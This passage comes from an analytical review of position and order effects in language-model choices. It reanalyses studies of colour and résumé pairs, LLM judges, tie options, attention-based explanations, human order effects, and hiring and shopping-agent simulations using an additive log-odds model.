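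Yin and colleagues illustrate this with the options worth 5 and 5.1 from the first section, where being listed first adds 0.2. To imitate temperature 1, they add a uniformly random amount between −0.4 and 0.4 to the first option. If the weaker option is first, it starts at 5.2 and wins unless the random amount is below −0.1, so the better option has a 37.5% chance. If the better option is first, it starts at 5.3 and wins unless the random amount is below −0.3, an 87.5% chance. Averaged over both orders, the better option wins 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% without the noise.

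The noise has to be large enough to change some choices but not so large that it obscures the preference. If it ranged only from −0.1 to 0.1, the first option would always win, and each option's share would stay at 50%. If it ranged from −4 to 4, the better option would win only 51% of the time. A share above 50% therefore shows which option the model favours, but not how strongly.

### Six hundred answers per pair

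Yin and colleagues looked for fragile preferences in the twelve colour pairs from their main experiment, which the models had decided almost entirely by position at temperature 0. They collected 600 answers per pair at temperature 1, half in each order. In eight of the pairs, one colour won significantly more often than the other, with 54% to 65% of the answers.

They did the same with twelve pairs of résumés. They used two names between which the models had shown little bias, Ashley Williams and Emily Smith, and gave each résumé each name equally often. Five pairs showed a significant preference, with the preferred résumé chosen 54% to 66% of the time. None of the five came from Claude 3 Haiku.

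The count of eight colour pairs needs two corrections. The reported p-values for colours match a one-sided test, which is too lenient when nobody predicted which colour would win. In a two-sided test, Llama 3 8B's preference between two yellows would no longer be significant.

The test is also too strict, because it ignores the order effect. If a model with no colour preference picks the first option 98% of the time, each colour gets almost exactly half the answers, with very little random variation. GPT-4o-mini picked the first of two blues 98% of the time in the main experiment, and it chose Aqua Mist in 53% of the 600 answers. The paper counts this as not significant, but it is about four standard errors from an even split once we allow for the order effect. Llama's preference between the yellows also becomes significant again. The corrected count is therefore about nine of twelve.

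The order effect also limits how large a preference can appear. Llama 3 8B chose the second of its two Harsh colours 84% of the time, so neither colour could have won more than 66% overall. Hot Pink won 65%, so when Llama chose the first colour, it was nearly always Hot Pink.

The next table gives rough estimates of d and b for the eight pairs that Yin and colleagues report as significant. The estimates combine each colour's share of the 600 answers with the share of first-place choices in the main experiment's 100 answers.

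| Model and tier | Favoured colour | Its share | Highest possible share | d | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Fair | Gentle Coral | 56% | 61% | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Plain | Eggshell White | 55% | 81% | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Harsh | Onyx | 56% | 71% | 0.4 | −1.4 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Ideal | Sky Blue | 54% | 77% | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Plain | Pale Linen | 64% | 70% | 1.0 | −1.7 |
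| Claude 3 Haiku, Harsh | Black | 61% | 65% | 1.1 | −2.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, Fair | Creamy Yellow | 54% | 64% | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, Harsh | Hot Pink | 65% | 66% | 1.9 | −2.7 |

Four of these preferences are slight, with d at 0.4 or below. But without the order effect, Claude 3 Haiku would choose Pale Linen over Oyster about 74% of the time, which is a moderate preference. The last row is the least certain, because its share is so close to the limit that a small error in the position figure changes d a lot. Yin and colleagues describe the preferences as small, and say this is because they chose colours that the models treated as equal at temperature 0. The order effect is another reason they look small.

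As in the gender comparison, a 50% result can hide a preference. In four of the seven résumé pairs with no significant preference, the model had chosen the same position at least 99% of the time in the main experiment's comparisons for that tier. GPT-4o-mini's results for top-tier résumés, for example, fit the definition of indifference, but they would also fit if the model had a clear preference and a much larger offset.

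### What "inferior" means here

Yin and colleagues conclude that order can lead a model to choose a strictly inferior option. "Inferior" here means only that the same model chooses the option less often when both orders are counted. Llama's preference for Hot Pink over Burgundy, for example, is not evidence of which colour would suit a child's room better.

Llama may be more likely to write "Hot Pink" than "Burgundy" whatever the question, and its choice may not reflect a judgement about the room. Asking which colour is worst would test this. If Llama still named Hot Pink more often, a habit of writing those words would be the better explanation. If it named Burgundy more often, the preference would be about how well the colours suit the room.

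The case for distortion is stronger when a question has a right answer. In *SciTrue*, Claude Opus usually recognised the right image, but the order sometimes led it to choose the wrong one anyway.

### Two explanations on one scale

In the additive model, indifference and distortion share the same mechanism. Indifference is the single point where d is 0. Preferences within |b| of that point are fragile, and those farther away are robust. A language model that gives its options even slightly different values is never exactly indifferent, so it is more useful to ask how large d is.

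Sampling can never establish that d is exactly 0. With 600 answers, the simple test detects a share of about 54% or more. Reliably detecting a true share of 51% would take about 20,000 answers. In practice, "indifferent" therefore means that the researchers found no preference, and reporting how large a preference the data still allow would be more informative.

A preference's class also depends on the prompt. Rewording that changes the offset, as in Fitch's experiment, can make a robust preference fragile even if the model values the options the same as before. A preference is therefore fragile only relative to a particular offset.

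### Allowing a tie

If a model answers "A" only because it can't declare a tie, the order effect should disappear when ties are allowed. Zheng and colleagues found that their judges always declared a tie when the two answers were identical. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also refused to choose between candidates with identical traits in Hämäläinen's study. Models can therefore report a tie when it is obvious.

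Models declare ties much less reliably when the options are similar but not identical. The standard prompt in Zheng and colleagues' near-tie test allowed ties, yet all three judges often changed their verdict when the answers swapped places, and Claude-v1 favoured the first answer in most pairs. This is good evidence that forced choices are not the only cause of order effects. It doesn't show that the judges had real preferences, because a judge may tend to name a winner even when it has no basis for one.

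Newer judges behave similarly. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of LLM judges in several languages, found that the judges kept their verdict in 64.8% of comparisons on average when the two answers swapped places. They chose the first answer in both orders in 15.0% of comparisons and the second in 4.2%. In most of the remaining 16%, they presumably switched between a win and a tie.

Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, used models to pick the best of several solutions to a problem by comparing them in pairs. They allowed "no preference" as an answer because forcing a choice between two equally good or bad solutions would add noise. Even so, GPT-5-mini chose the first solution in 68% of comparisons between Qwen3-8B's answers to problems from a mathematics competition. When it compared solutions by GPT-5.2, it chose the first 32% to 36% of the time across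 five tasks.

Guan and Du interpret rates below 50% as a mild preference for the second solution. But if their totals include "no preference" answers, a rate of 35% could also mean that 30% of answers expressed no preference and the rest split evenly. "No preference" answers can't explain the 68% rate, because they could only have lowered it.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found the opposite in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They revisited a claim in *Utility Engineering* that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries, with every pair in both orders and three repeats, at temperature 1. The model always chose "No preference" when that was the midpoint of a five-point scale, but it ranked some countries above others on a four-point scale with no midpoint.

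The ranking suggests that GPT-4o had some preference that it did not express when it could choose the neutral answer. Khan and colleagues averaged over both orders, so an indifferent model that always favoured the first country when forced to choose would have given every country the same score. GPT-4o may also have learned in training to treat all lives as equal when asked about them directly. A model may give a neutral answer even when d is not 0.

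A model can also prefer one of two answers when its separate scores for them are tied. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) tested GPT-5 on the same pairs of answers in two ways. GPT-5 tied 59.8% of pairs when it scored the answers separately, but only 3.9% when it compared them directly and could choose "A", "B" or "TIE". In 3,662 pairs, the scores tied although one answer was better by a reference standard. In direct comparison, GPT-5 chose a winner in 97.9% of these pairs, and its accuracy was 78.5%. Most of these ties therefore came from a coarse scoring scale, and the model could still tell the answers apart.

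Allowing ties can also make a judge's verdicts less coherent. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that allowing them produced more sets of three answers with inconsistent verdicts, and suggested that the judge may declare a tie instead of looking for subtle differences. A threshold for ties would produce such inconsistencies. Suppose a judge declares a tie whenever |d| is below 0.5. If A leads B by 0.4 and B leads C by 0.4, the judge calls both pairs ties but prefers A to C, because A leads C by 0.8. If both ties were exact, A and C would tie as well.

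A threshold would also account for much of the variation between these studies. Identical answers fall below any threshold. GPT-5's threshold for direct comparisons appears to be very low, while GPT-4o's threshold for the value of human lives appears to be high. The share of ties depends on this threshold as well as on d, so it is a poor measure of indifference on its own.

### Changing the offset

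A more direct test is to change a judge's positional habit and count the flips. If flips come only from indifference, the judge should choose a different position in the same pairs, and the number of flips should stay the same. If an offset is overriding small preferences, a stronger offset should cause more flips and a weaker one fewer.

*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) reports an experiment on a Qwen judge and a Gemma judge, both of which originally leaned towards the first position. The researchers gave the judges a "prior" towards one position and counted how often the votes for two answers split two to two. A prior towards the first position raised Gemma's rate of even splits by 5.8 percentage points (95% interval 3.1 to 8.5), and a prior towards the second position lowered Qwen's by 2.2 points (0.3 to 4.1).

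The additive model predicts the direction of both changes, while the indifference account predicts neither change. In one set of questions, Qwen's even splits caused by favouring the first position fell from 11.0% to 4.2%. Other kinds of even split replaced only about three fifths of the lost ones, so in the remaining cases the judge apparently had a preference that the original offset had hidden. The evidence is still tentative, because the researchers pooled the results in an unplanned analysis and some sets of questions showed no clear effect.

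### Token probabilities and other choices

Sampling works worst when the order effect is strongest, but token probabilities can help. Suppose d is 0.5 and b is 6. The model would choose option A 99.85% of the time when it is first and 0.4% when it is second. In 600 answers, it would choose the second option listed only about twice, far too few times to reveal a preference. But the two probabilities correspond to log-odds of 6.5 and −5.5, which average to 0.5, the correct value of d. Two requests would be enough if the developer makes the probabilities available and the model answers without reasoning first.

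A recovered preference is more convincing if it predicts other choices. A researcher could fit utilities using only the pairs that do not flip, then check whether those utilities predict the sign of d in the pairs that flip. If the model were indifferent in the flipping pairs, the predictions would be right about half the time.

The held-out test in *Utility Engineering* could also be extended to compare two ways of handling flips. One would record every flip as an exact 50–50 split. The other would include an order term, as Cai and colleagues do for judges, and use the choice probabilities in each order. If the second predicted held-out choices better, the pairs that flip would reflect real preferences. If both did equally well, treating flips as indifference would lose nothing.

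## Possible causes of the order effect

In *Utility Engineering*, GPT-4o often answered "A" whichever outcome came first. The outcome labelled A was also listed first, so the model may have favoured either the letter or the first position. Swapping the outcomes can't show which, because the outcome moved to first position is then labelled A.

### Labels and places

Swapping the labels separates the effect of position from the effect of the label. Let p be the log-odds that an option gains from standing first, and l the log-odds that it gains from being called A. With the usual labels, the first of two equally good options has an advantage of p + l. If the prompt calls the first option B and the second A, the advantage is p − l. The average of the two advantages is p, and half their difference is l. Suppose a model picks the first option 75% of the time with the usual labels and 45% of the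 time with the labels swapped. The log-odds are about 1.1 and −0.2, so p is 0.45 and l is 0.65. More than half of this model's apparent primacy bias would come from the label.

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested how answer letters affect the choices of 20 models. (A different Zheng group built MT-bench.) Llama-30B got 68.2% of MMLU questions right when every correct answer was moved to A, but 41.2% when every correct answer was moved to D. Falcon-Instruct-40B showed the opposite pattern, with 38.3% for A and 69.1% for D. They measured bias as the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across the letters, which would be near 0 for an unbiased model.

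They then ran one test with the option letters shuffled, for example to B, D, A, C, and another with the letters removed, so that the model had to answer with the text of an option. GPT-3.5-turbo's standard deviation on MMLU was 5.5 points with ordinary labels, 5.1 with shuffled labels and 1.0 without labels. Most of its bias therefore depended on the letters.

The results for the other models were less clear. Averaged over all 20, removing the letters lowered the standard deviation from about 12.4 points to 6.0, so roughly half of the unevenness remained. Llama-30B's fell only from 8.5 to 7.0, and Llama-2-13B's rose from 7.5 to 9.6, perhaps because the effects of letter and place had partly offset each other. Some of the average fall may come from a change in method. For the open models, Zheng and colleagues normally compared the probabilities of the letters, but without letters they compared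 the probabilities of whole answers, adjusted for length.

Llama models of different sizes favoured different letters, although they were trained on the same data. So a model's preference for a letter can't come only from how often that letter was the right answer in the training data.

The nearest evidence on close choices comes from Padolsey's *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, an essay for the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. Across eight models, "Response B" won about 61% of comparisons with "Response A". Replacing these labels with abstract ones such as "ID_123" reduced the bias by 4 to 7 points. If that reduction applies to the 61% average, the original labels account for between a third and two thirds of the 11-point lean towards B, and the response's position or something else accounts for the rest. Padolsey doesn't give the number of comparisons used, and abstract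 labels may also bias a model's choice.

In *Reducing Selection Bias in Large Language Models*, Eicher and Irgolič (2024) gave two older models random lists of 5 to 26 letters or numbers and asked for any three, so no item was a better choice than another. Because each letter appeared in many positions, they could measure how much the models favoured a letter separately from how much they favoured a position. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured early positions. In short lists, Claude Instant avoided the first position and favoured the third, and in long lists it almost never chose certain letters.

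GPT-3.5-turbo often returned the first three items in their original order, and did so more often when it had to choose the items and write the answer in a fixed data format in the same request. When Eicher and Irgolič moved the formatting to a second request, this behavior fell by 37% to 81%, depending on the condition. They suggest that the combined task overloads the model, though they did not measure load independently.

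Neither labels nor formatting can explain the shift from the first position to the second in Yin and colleagues' experiments. The colour prompt did not label the options with letters or numbers, the model answered with the name of a colour, and the required format was the same for good colours and bad ones.

### How a model reads the list

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that process text in layers. In each layer, every token receives information from other tokens through attention, a set of weights that determine how much each one contributes. Chat models generally use causal attention, in which a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. When a model compares two résumés, the first can therefore affect how it processes the second, but not the reverse.

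Causal attention also gives early tokens more ways to influence the answer. Take a text of three tokens in which each token spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it. After one layer, the third token is an equal mixture of all three. The next layer mixes the three again, but by then the second token is half made up of the first, and the third token is one-third made up of it. The first token's share of the third is therefore 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/9, or 61%, compared with 28% for the second and 11% for the third. After a third layer, the shares are 79%, 18% and 4%.

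Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, prove a general version, in which the first token's share approaches 100% as layers are added to a simplified network, regardless of the text. The first token of a real prompt belongs to the instructions, so this limit doesn't directly favour the first option. But the upper bound on a token's share shrinks faster for later tokens, which favours the first option over the second. Real models also have connections that carry each token's own state forward from layer to layer, which the simplified network lacks. These connections should slow the drift towards the start.

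A transformer also needs position encoding, which represents how far apart two tokens are. The most common type, rotary position embedding (RoPE), rotates the vectors used to match tokens with each other by an angle that depends on each token's position. This tends to weaken attention between distant tokens, so RoPE favours recent text within a single layer, whereas causal attention's bias toward early text grows with each added layer.

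Wu and colleagues calculate the balance for a simpler encoding, in which attention shrinks by a factor of e^m for every token of distance. With t layers, the text with the most influence lies t/(e^m − 1) tokens back. For 32 layers, that is about 304 tokens when m = 0.1 and about 145 when m = 0.2. Doubling the number of layers doubles the distance.

They checked the theory on small networks that had to find an item in a list of eight and return its label. During training, the right item was equally likely to be in any place. In the tests, the same item appeared in two places with different labels. The networks favoured the earlier copy, and networks with more layers favoured it more strongly. Both position encodings weakened this bias, RoPE less than the simpler one. In another experiment, the right item was always first or last during training, and networks with position encoding did best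 at both ends and worst in the middle. The direction of a position bias can therefore come from the training data as well as from the network's design. This fits the suggestion by Labruna and colleagues that models learned from online debates to favour the second Reddit argument.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, looked for the same two effects in Llama 3 8B. They used a 20-document test like the one in the first section, but stopped the documents from attending to one another. They compared the results with those under normal attention and concluded that causal attention generally favours distant text, while RoPE favours nearby text. They also proved that document order can affect the output only through these two components. If every document can attend to every other, and the model assigns positions by relevance instead of by prompt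 order, the output is the same for every order.

This proof shows how order affects a model's choice, but not which option will benefit. The researchers also tested models as judges on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. The table gives results for six sizes of Qwen-1.5-Chat, with offsets calculated by the method in the first section.

| | 1.8B | 4B | 7B | 32B | 72B | 110B |
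|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right when the better answer is first | 36% | 30% | 61% | 74% | 80% | 87% |
| Right when the better answer is second | 66% | 77% | 60% | 75% | 70% | 76% |
| Estimated offset | −0.6 | −1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models tend towards primacy and smaller ones towards recency. That fits the theory loosely, since larger models usually have more layers. But the 4B model favours the second answer more strongly than the 1.8B model does, and models of different sizes also differ in many other ways. Llama 3 8B, which Yin and colleagues also tested, chose the better answer 67.5% of the time when it came first and 66.3% when it came second. Order might not have affected the model's choices on these pairs, or the model might have favoured the first of two good answers and the second of two poor ones, so that the two effects cancelled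 out. Sorting the pairs by the quality of both answers would show which explanation is right.

A token's position can also affect the model's internal state. *Mitigate Position Bias in Large Language Models via Scaling a Single Dimension* (2024) identifies components of that state that rise or fall steadily with position, and attributes part of the bias in attention to them. The paper used a retrieval task in which the model had to find the value for a given key in a list of 50 key-value pairs.

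*One Bias After Another* (2026) is more relevant to preference because it studies reward models, which score answers for use in training chat models. When the researchers found and removed the internal signal for an option's position, the gap in accuracy between first and last position shrank in many of the models but didn't disappear. Before the removal, most models favoured the first answer, but DeBERTa strongly favoured the last. DeBERTa is an older design in which every token can attend to every other, so a model can have a large position bias without causal attention.

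Neither causal attention nor position encoding explains a preference that reverses with quality, because both apply the same rules to attractive and unattractive colours. The length of the options could matter, since the balance between the two effects depends on distance. By Wu and colleagues' calculation, longer options push the first one further back, possibly beyond the point of greatest influence. Strong résumés are probably longer, so models would be expected to favour the second, but GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B all favoured the first.

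An option can have more influence on a model's answer without being preferred. If the first résumé has more influence but is full of failures, that influence may count against it. Unequal influence would produce a reversal only if the model also had some standard for telling good options from bad ones.

### Comparison with a reference point

Yin and colleagues propose that a model may form an implicit standard from its training data, such as an idea of an ordinary colour or résumé, and judge each option by contrast with it. Options above the standard would then seem better than they are, and options below it worse. They suggest that this leads models to favour earlier options when the options are good and later ones when they are poor.

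The proposal must also assume that the contrast affects the first option more, because inflating two good options equally would favor neither position. The model may compare the first option with the standard but the second mainly with the first. A good second option would then seem unremarkable beside a good first one, and a bad second option would seem no worse than a bad first one.

In Hellström's sensation-weighting model, which Englund and Hellström (2013) use in *Beware how you compare*, people judge each option partly by its own value and partly by a reference level, r. An option of value v feels worth s × v + (1 − s) × r, where the weight s depends on whether the option comes first or second. Suppose r is 5, the first option has a weight of 0.9 and the second has a weight of 0.6. Two options worth 8 then feel like 7.7 and 6.8, so people prefer the first, but two options worth 2 feel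 like 2.3 and 3.2, so they prefer the second.

For two options of equal value v, the advantage of the first is k(s₁ − s₂)(v − r) + c, where k sets the scale and c is any lean that does not depend on value. This expression replaces the constant offset b in the additive model from the first section. If c is 0 and the first option has the larger weight, the offset is positive when v is above r, zero when v equals r, and negative when v is below r.

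This formula fits part of the evidence from models. GPT-4o-mini chose the first colour less often in each lower tier, from 98% in the top tier to 21% in the lowest. But Llama 3 8B chose the first colour more often in the second tier (86%) than in the top tier (72%), whereas the formula predicts a smaller advantage in the second tier. The tiers used different colours, so this is only weak evidence against the formula.

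The preference for the middle of three options is harder for the formula to explain, as Yin and colleagues acknowledge. The obvious extension is to give each of the three places its own weight. Among equally good options above r, the place with the largest weight would be chosen most often and the place with the smallest weight least often. Below r, this ranking would reverse, so the middle could be chosen most often among poor options only if it was chosen least often among good ones. GPT-4o-mini's choices contradict this prediction. Among top-tier résumés it chose the last one 1% of the time and the middle one 9%, so it should have chosen the last one most often among weak résumés. Instead, it chose the middle one 82% of the time. Claude 3 Haiku's choices of the best and worst colours contradict the prediction in the same way. Adding a separate constant for each place would make the formula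 fit, but only by assuming the preference for the middle instead of explaining it.

The reference point and the architecture could together explain the order effect in pairs. Causal attention might give the first option more weight, and the comparison with a standard would determine whether that weight helps or hurts the option. This is speculation, because the studies of attention did not vary the quality of the options and Yin and colleagues did not examine the models' internals. A simple test would be to show a model several weak résumés before asking it to choose between two mediocre ones. If the reference level adapts to the context, as Englund and Hellström assume it does in people, the model should choose the first of the two more often than it would without the weak résumés.

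### Similar shifts in people

The quality-dependent shift also occurs in people, although Yin and colleagues write that it appears to be unique to language models. Englund and Hellström had already reported it in 2012. They printed two words at the left and right edges of a page, with statements such as "I like more than" between them. Participants tended to prefer the left-hand word when both things were attractive, such as an apple and a pear, and the right-hand word when both were unpleasant, such as a headache and a stomach ache. The effect changed in proportion to how much people liked the pair. Participants read from left to right, so the left-hand word came first and the effect ran in the same direction as in the models.

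Their 2013 paper reports experiments on the cause of this shift. A statement like "apple I like more than pear" makes the apple the subject of the comparison and the pear the thing it is compared with. In the first experiment, 168 students compared 24 pairs, still side by side, but marked their preference next to an arrow that pointed to one of the two. The wording no longer set a direction, and the shift disappeared. In the published averages, students preferred the left item by about 0.04 in both the six best-liked pairs and the six most disliked, on a scale where the strongest preference was 2.5. The second experiment used the original statements again but placed the words one above the other, and the shift returned.

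One explanation is that people check the other option for the subject's distinctive features and fail to find some of them. The subject then seems better if the missing features are attractive and worse if they are unpleasant. Englund and Hellström think that people also pay more attention to the subject, which would give it the larger weight in the formula.

Other human studies suggest that people favour the second of two good options, the reverse of what happens in the models. Englund and Hellström describe a 1967 experiment by the psychologist Koh, whose participants tended to prefer the second of two pleasant pieces of music and the first of two unpleasant ones. Hellström, in *Time-Order Effects for Aesthetic Preference*, played people pairs of jingles and showed them pairs of colour patterns, one after the other. He found that the second had the greater weight, which by the formula favours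 the second when both are good. He also puts the reference level below the average jingle or pattern, so a reference point need not be the average option. This may be because people compare the jingles and patterns with silence or a blank screen.

| Study | Choice | Two good options | Two bad options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | models, résumés and colours | first | second |
| Englund and Hellström, with a set direction | people, printed words | first | second |
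| Englund and Hellström, with no set direction | people, printed words | no shift | no shift |
| Koh | people, music in sequence | second | first |
| *When the best appears to be saved for last* | people, options in sequence | last | first |
| Carney and Banaji | people, options in quick succession | first | first |

The two sequence studies that found an advantage for the last good option are consistent with Li and Epley's explanation, fading memory. A model has both options in its prompt when it answers, so that explanation doesn't apply, and it also predicts the opposite of the effect seen in models. It may not explain every sequence effect in people either. In *Order in Choice Effects of Serial Position on Preferences*, Mantonakis, Rodero and colleagues gave people two to five wines to taste in turn and found a large advantage for the first. If the tasters liked the wines, fading memory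 should have given the last one the advantage.

In one experiment, Carney and Banaji had people choose between criminals to test whether coming first only exaggerates how good or bad an option seems, which is close to the reference-point idea. Exaggeration should have made the first criminal less popular, but people still preferred him. This is evidence against exaggeration as the whole explanation, at least for quick choices by people.

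The only human result that runs in the same direction as the models' depends on how the comparison is worded. Yin and colleagues' colour prompt asked only which colour was best, so it did not set a direction of comparison. A model might still supply one itself. If causal attention led it to do so, the second option would be the natural subject of the comparison, because the model processes it with access to the first. The checklist explanation would then predict a preference for the second of two good options, which is the opposite of the models' result. Researchers could test the effect of wording by keeping the list in one order and asking either whether the first colour is better than the second or whether the second is better than the first. If the favoured position changed with the question, the direction of comparison would be a cause in models too.

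## Hiring and shopping simulations

Order also changes models' choices in several studies that simulate hiring and shopping, where the options are whole CVs or product listings with prices and reviews. These tasks are more realistic than choosing between colour names or lists of traits, but harder to control. It is also harder to tell how close the options were, because most of the researchers were studying something else, such as gender bias or sensitivity to price.

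### Pairs of CVs

*Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) tested 22 models on 70 professions. Thirteen models together wrote ten CVs and ten job descriptions for each profession. For each job description, Rozado drew two CVs from the same profession, put a man's name on one and a woman's on the other, and asked which candidate was more qualified. He then swapped the names and asked again. The models chose the candidate listed first in 63.5% of 30,690 valid choices. Twenty-one models significantly favoured the first candidate, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking favoured the second.

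Rozado swapped the names but apparently kept the CVs in the same order. If a model chose the first CV both times, we can't tell whether it preferred that CV or the first position. The average across pairs is more informative, because a random draw puts the better CV first about half the time. With 700 pairs, chance would typically shift the average by about two points, even for a model that always chose the better CV, so it can't plausibly explain a lean of 13.5 points.

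The candidates had names instead of letters, so the preference for the first candidate doesn't come from a preference for the letter "A" either. Rozado tested the effect of letters separately by replacing the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" and giving each CV each label once. Candidate A won 52.3% of the time, an advantage of about 0.1 in log-odds, compared with about 0.55 for first place in the main experiment. Labels had a much larger effect in the exam questions described in the previous section.

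Women won 56.9% of all choices. Each gender came first half the time, so the totals imply that the first candidate won about 70% of the time when she was a woman and 57% when he was a man. The method in the first section gives an advantage of about 0.57 in log-odds for being first and about 0.30 for having a woman's name.

Rozado calls the CVs closely matched because similar prompts produced them, and he did not test unequal pairs. However, the 13 models that wrote the CVs differed in ability, and in some pairs one CV may have suited the job much better than the other. The models also scored each CV separately from 1 to 10, but Rozado used these scores only to compare men with women. Sorting the pairs by score difference would show whether the advantage of being listed first shrinks as the difference grows.

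Close pairs are realistic in one respect. Rozado points out that employers usually narrow the field to a few finalists with similar qualifications, so the last and most important choice is often close.

Order effects also seem to occur in longer lists. According to *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026), models select a relevant item more often when it appears early in the prompt than at the end. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) used lists of up to 160 options and found that choices shifted further towards the start as the lists grew, although the right answers were spread evenly. Longer lists contain more close rivals to the best option, but also more text for the model to overlook, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of near ties.

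### Two descriptions of the same product

In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested whether models favour text written by other models. For each of 109 products, they paired a description by a person with one by a language model, and asked a model which product to recommend. They did the same with abstracts of 100 scientific papers and plot summaries of 250 films. They showed every pair in both orders. The table gives the share of valid choices that went to the first item.

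| Model | Products | Papers | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 57% | 47% | 73% |
| GPT-3.5 | 47% | 55% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73% | 58% | 68% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 54% | 54% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 57% | 40% | 54% |

(The paper's main text gives 69% for GPT-3.5 on products, which conflicts with the 47% in its own table.)

Both descriptions in a pair were of the same item, so a buyer had no reason to prefer either product. The models still chose GPT-4's descriptions over the human ones 89% of the time, so these were not close choices for them.

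The widely repeated figure that GPT-4 chose the first product about 75% of the time comes from an earlier version of the study, *AI AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), and is based on 79 valid comparisons. In that version, GPT-4 chose its own descriptions over human ones about 88% of the time. With that preference across both orders, it could have chosen the first item at most 62% of the time, so the 75% must come from other comparisons. These may have involved GPT-3.5's descriptions, which GPT-4 chose only 55% to 62% of the time. If so, the order effect was larger where the preference was weaker, as the near-tie account predicts.

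Laurito and colleagues also warn that their study may understate the preference for LLM text, because a strong order effect can hide a preference, as in the earlier comparison of men and women. In their example, a model takes the first item 80% of the time, whatever the texts contain. In the other 20% of cases, it chooses by content and picks the LLM's text 90% of the time. The choices made by position split evenly between the two kinds of text, so the LLM's text wins only 40% + 18% = 58% of the time overall, which looks like a mild preference.

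The example assumes that either position or content decides each choice. In the additive model, both affect every choice, and the same results imply a weaker preference. The model in the example would choose the LLM's text 98% of the time when it came first and 18% when it came second. The log-odds, 3.9 and −1.5, average 1.2, so without the order effect the model would choose the LLM's text about 77% of the time. The 58% figure is too low under both accounts, but the corrected figure depends considerably on which account is used.

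The masking is milder in the real data because no model in the table chose the first item as often as the model in the example, which would do so 90% of the time. Laurito and colleagues report that models chose GPT-4's film summaries 70% of the time. If GPT-4 chose its own summaries at that rate, its underlying preference for them would be about 78% in the additive model and 88% if each choice depended only on position or only on content.

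### Eight products on a page

Shopping agents are programs that use a language model to choose and buy products for a user. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested three models in this role with a mock online shop. The shop displayed eight products in two rows of four, and each model received a screenshot, explained its reasoning and chose a product. The researchers ran 500 trials in each of eight categories, such as toothpaste and washing machines, randomising the products' positions and badges and varying their prices, ratings and numbers of reviews.

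They then estimated how much each factor added to a product's appeal, on the same log-odds scale as the positional offset. In a second version of the test, the models received the products as a plain text list with no images. The table shows the shares these estimates imply for eight identical products. Each product would get 12.5% if position had no effect.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
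|---|---|---|---|
| Most favoured place on the page | top row, second column (27%) | top row, first column (37%) | top row, third column (20%) |
| Least favoured place on the page | bottom row, first column (3%) | bottom row, third column (4%) | bottom row, second column (6%) |
| Most favoured place in the list | first (30%) | first (27%) | third (22%) |
| Least favoured place in the list | eighth (4%) | seventh (8%) | fourth (8%) |

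All three models favoured the top row, but they differed in which columns they favoured. The order effect remained without images, so it doesn't depend on how the models read a screenshot.

Most of the other studies measure only how often each position wins, but Allouah and colleagues also estimate how large a difference in price or rating the order effect can outweigh. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, a seller whose product moved from the bottom row to the top could raise its price by 113% without losing sales. The increase was 91% for GPT-4.1 and 17% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. By the same estimates, the top row was worth about a quarter of a star in the average rating for Claude Sonnet 4, an eighth for GPT-4.1 and a sixteenth for Gemini.

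In another test, the eight listings were identical except that one was 1%, 5% or 10% cheaper. A model choosing at random would miss the cheaper one 87.5% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed it 64% of the time at a 1% discount, 37% at 5% and 33% at 10%. GPT-4.1 missed it 9%, 1% and 1% of the time at the same discounts. Smaller discounts generally led to more mistakes. Allouah and colleagues report how often the models failed but not which positions they chose when they did, so we can't tell from these results whether order caused any of the mistakes.

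The models' explanations suggest more than one cause. In some, the model treated all eight products as identical, which looks like indifference. In others, it noticed the lower price but dismissed it, for example as a display error.

A small difference between two products did not always make the choice close. In the main experiment, a 1% price cut added only about 0.016 to the log-odds of Claude Sonnet 4 choosing a product, which would barely change its choices. Yet when price was the only difference, the model chose the cheaper product 99.5% of the time. It did worse when one product was rated 0.1 stars higher, failing to choose that product 29% of the time, although 0.1 stars counted about 30 times as much as a 1% price cut in the main experiment. How much a difference affects a model's choice evidently depends on what else differs, so we can't judge from prices and ratings alone how close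 a choice is for it.

The offset also depended on the instructions. When Allouah and colleagues told the models to ignore position, most of the effect remained. When they added that the user was price sensitive, the advantage of first place over last in the text list fell from 1.95 to 1.15 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.74 to almost nothing for GPT-4.1. A clear criterion apparently gave the models a stronger reason to choose one product and also reduced the offset itself.

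A model update can have a similar effect. A preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash very slightly favoured the bottom row, while the official release clearly favoured the top. The most popular office lamp also changed, although the products were the same.

### The first offer to arrive

A model choosing from a shop page or a list has all the options in front of it, but an agent in a market where sellers send offers one at a time can buy before it has seen the rest. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested both situations in a simulated market run by Microsoft researchers. Some agents represented customers who wanted a meal or a contractor, and others represented the businesses. The customers' agents searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them, received proposals and paid for one.

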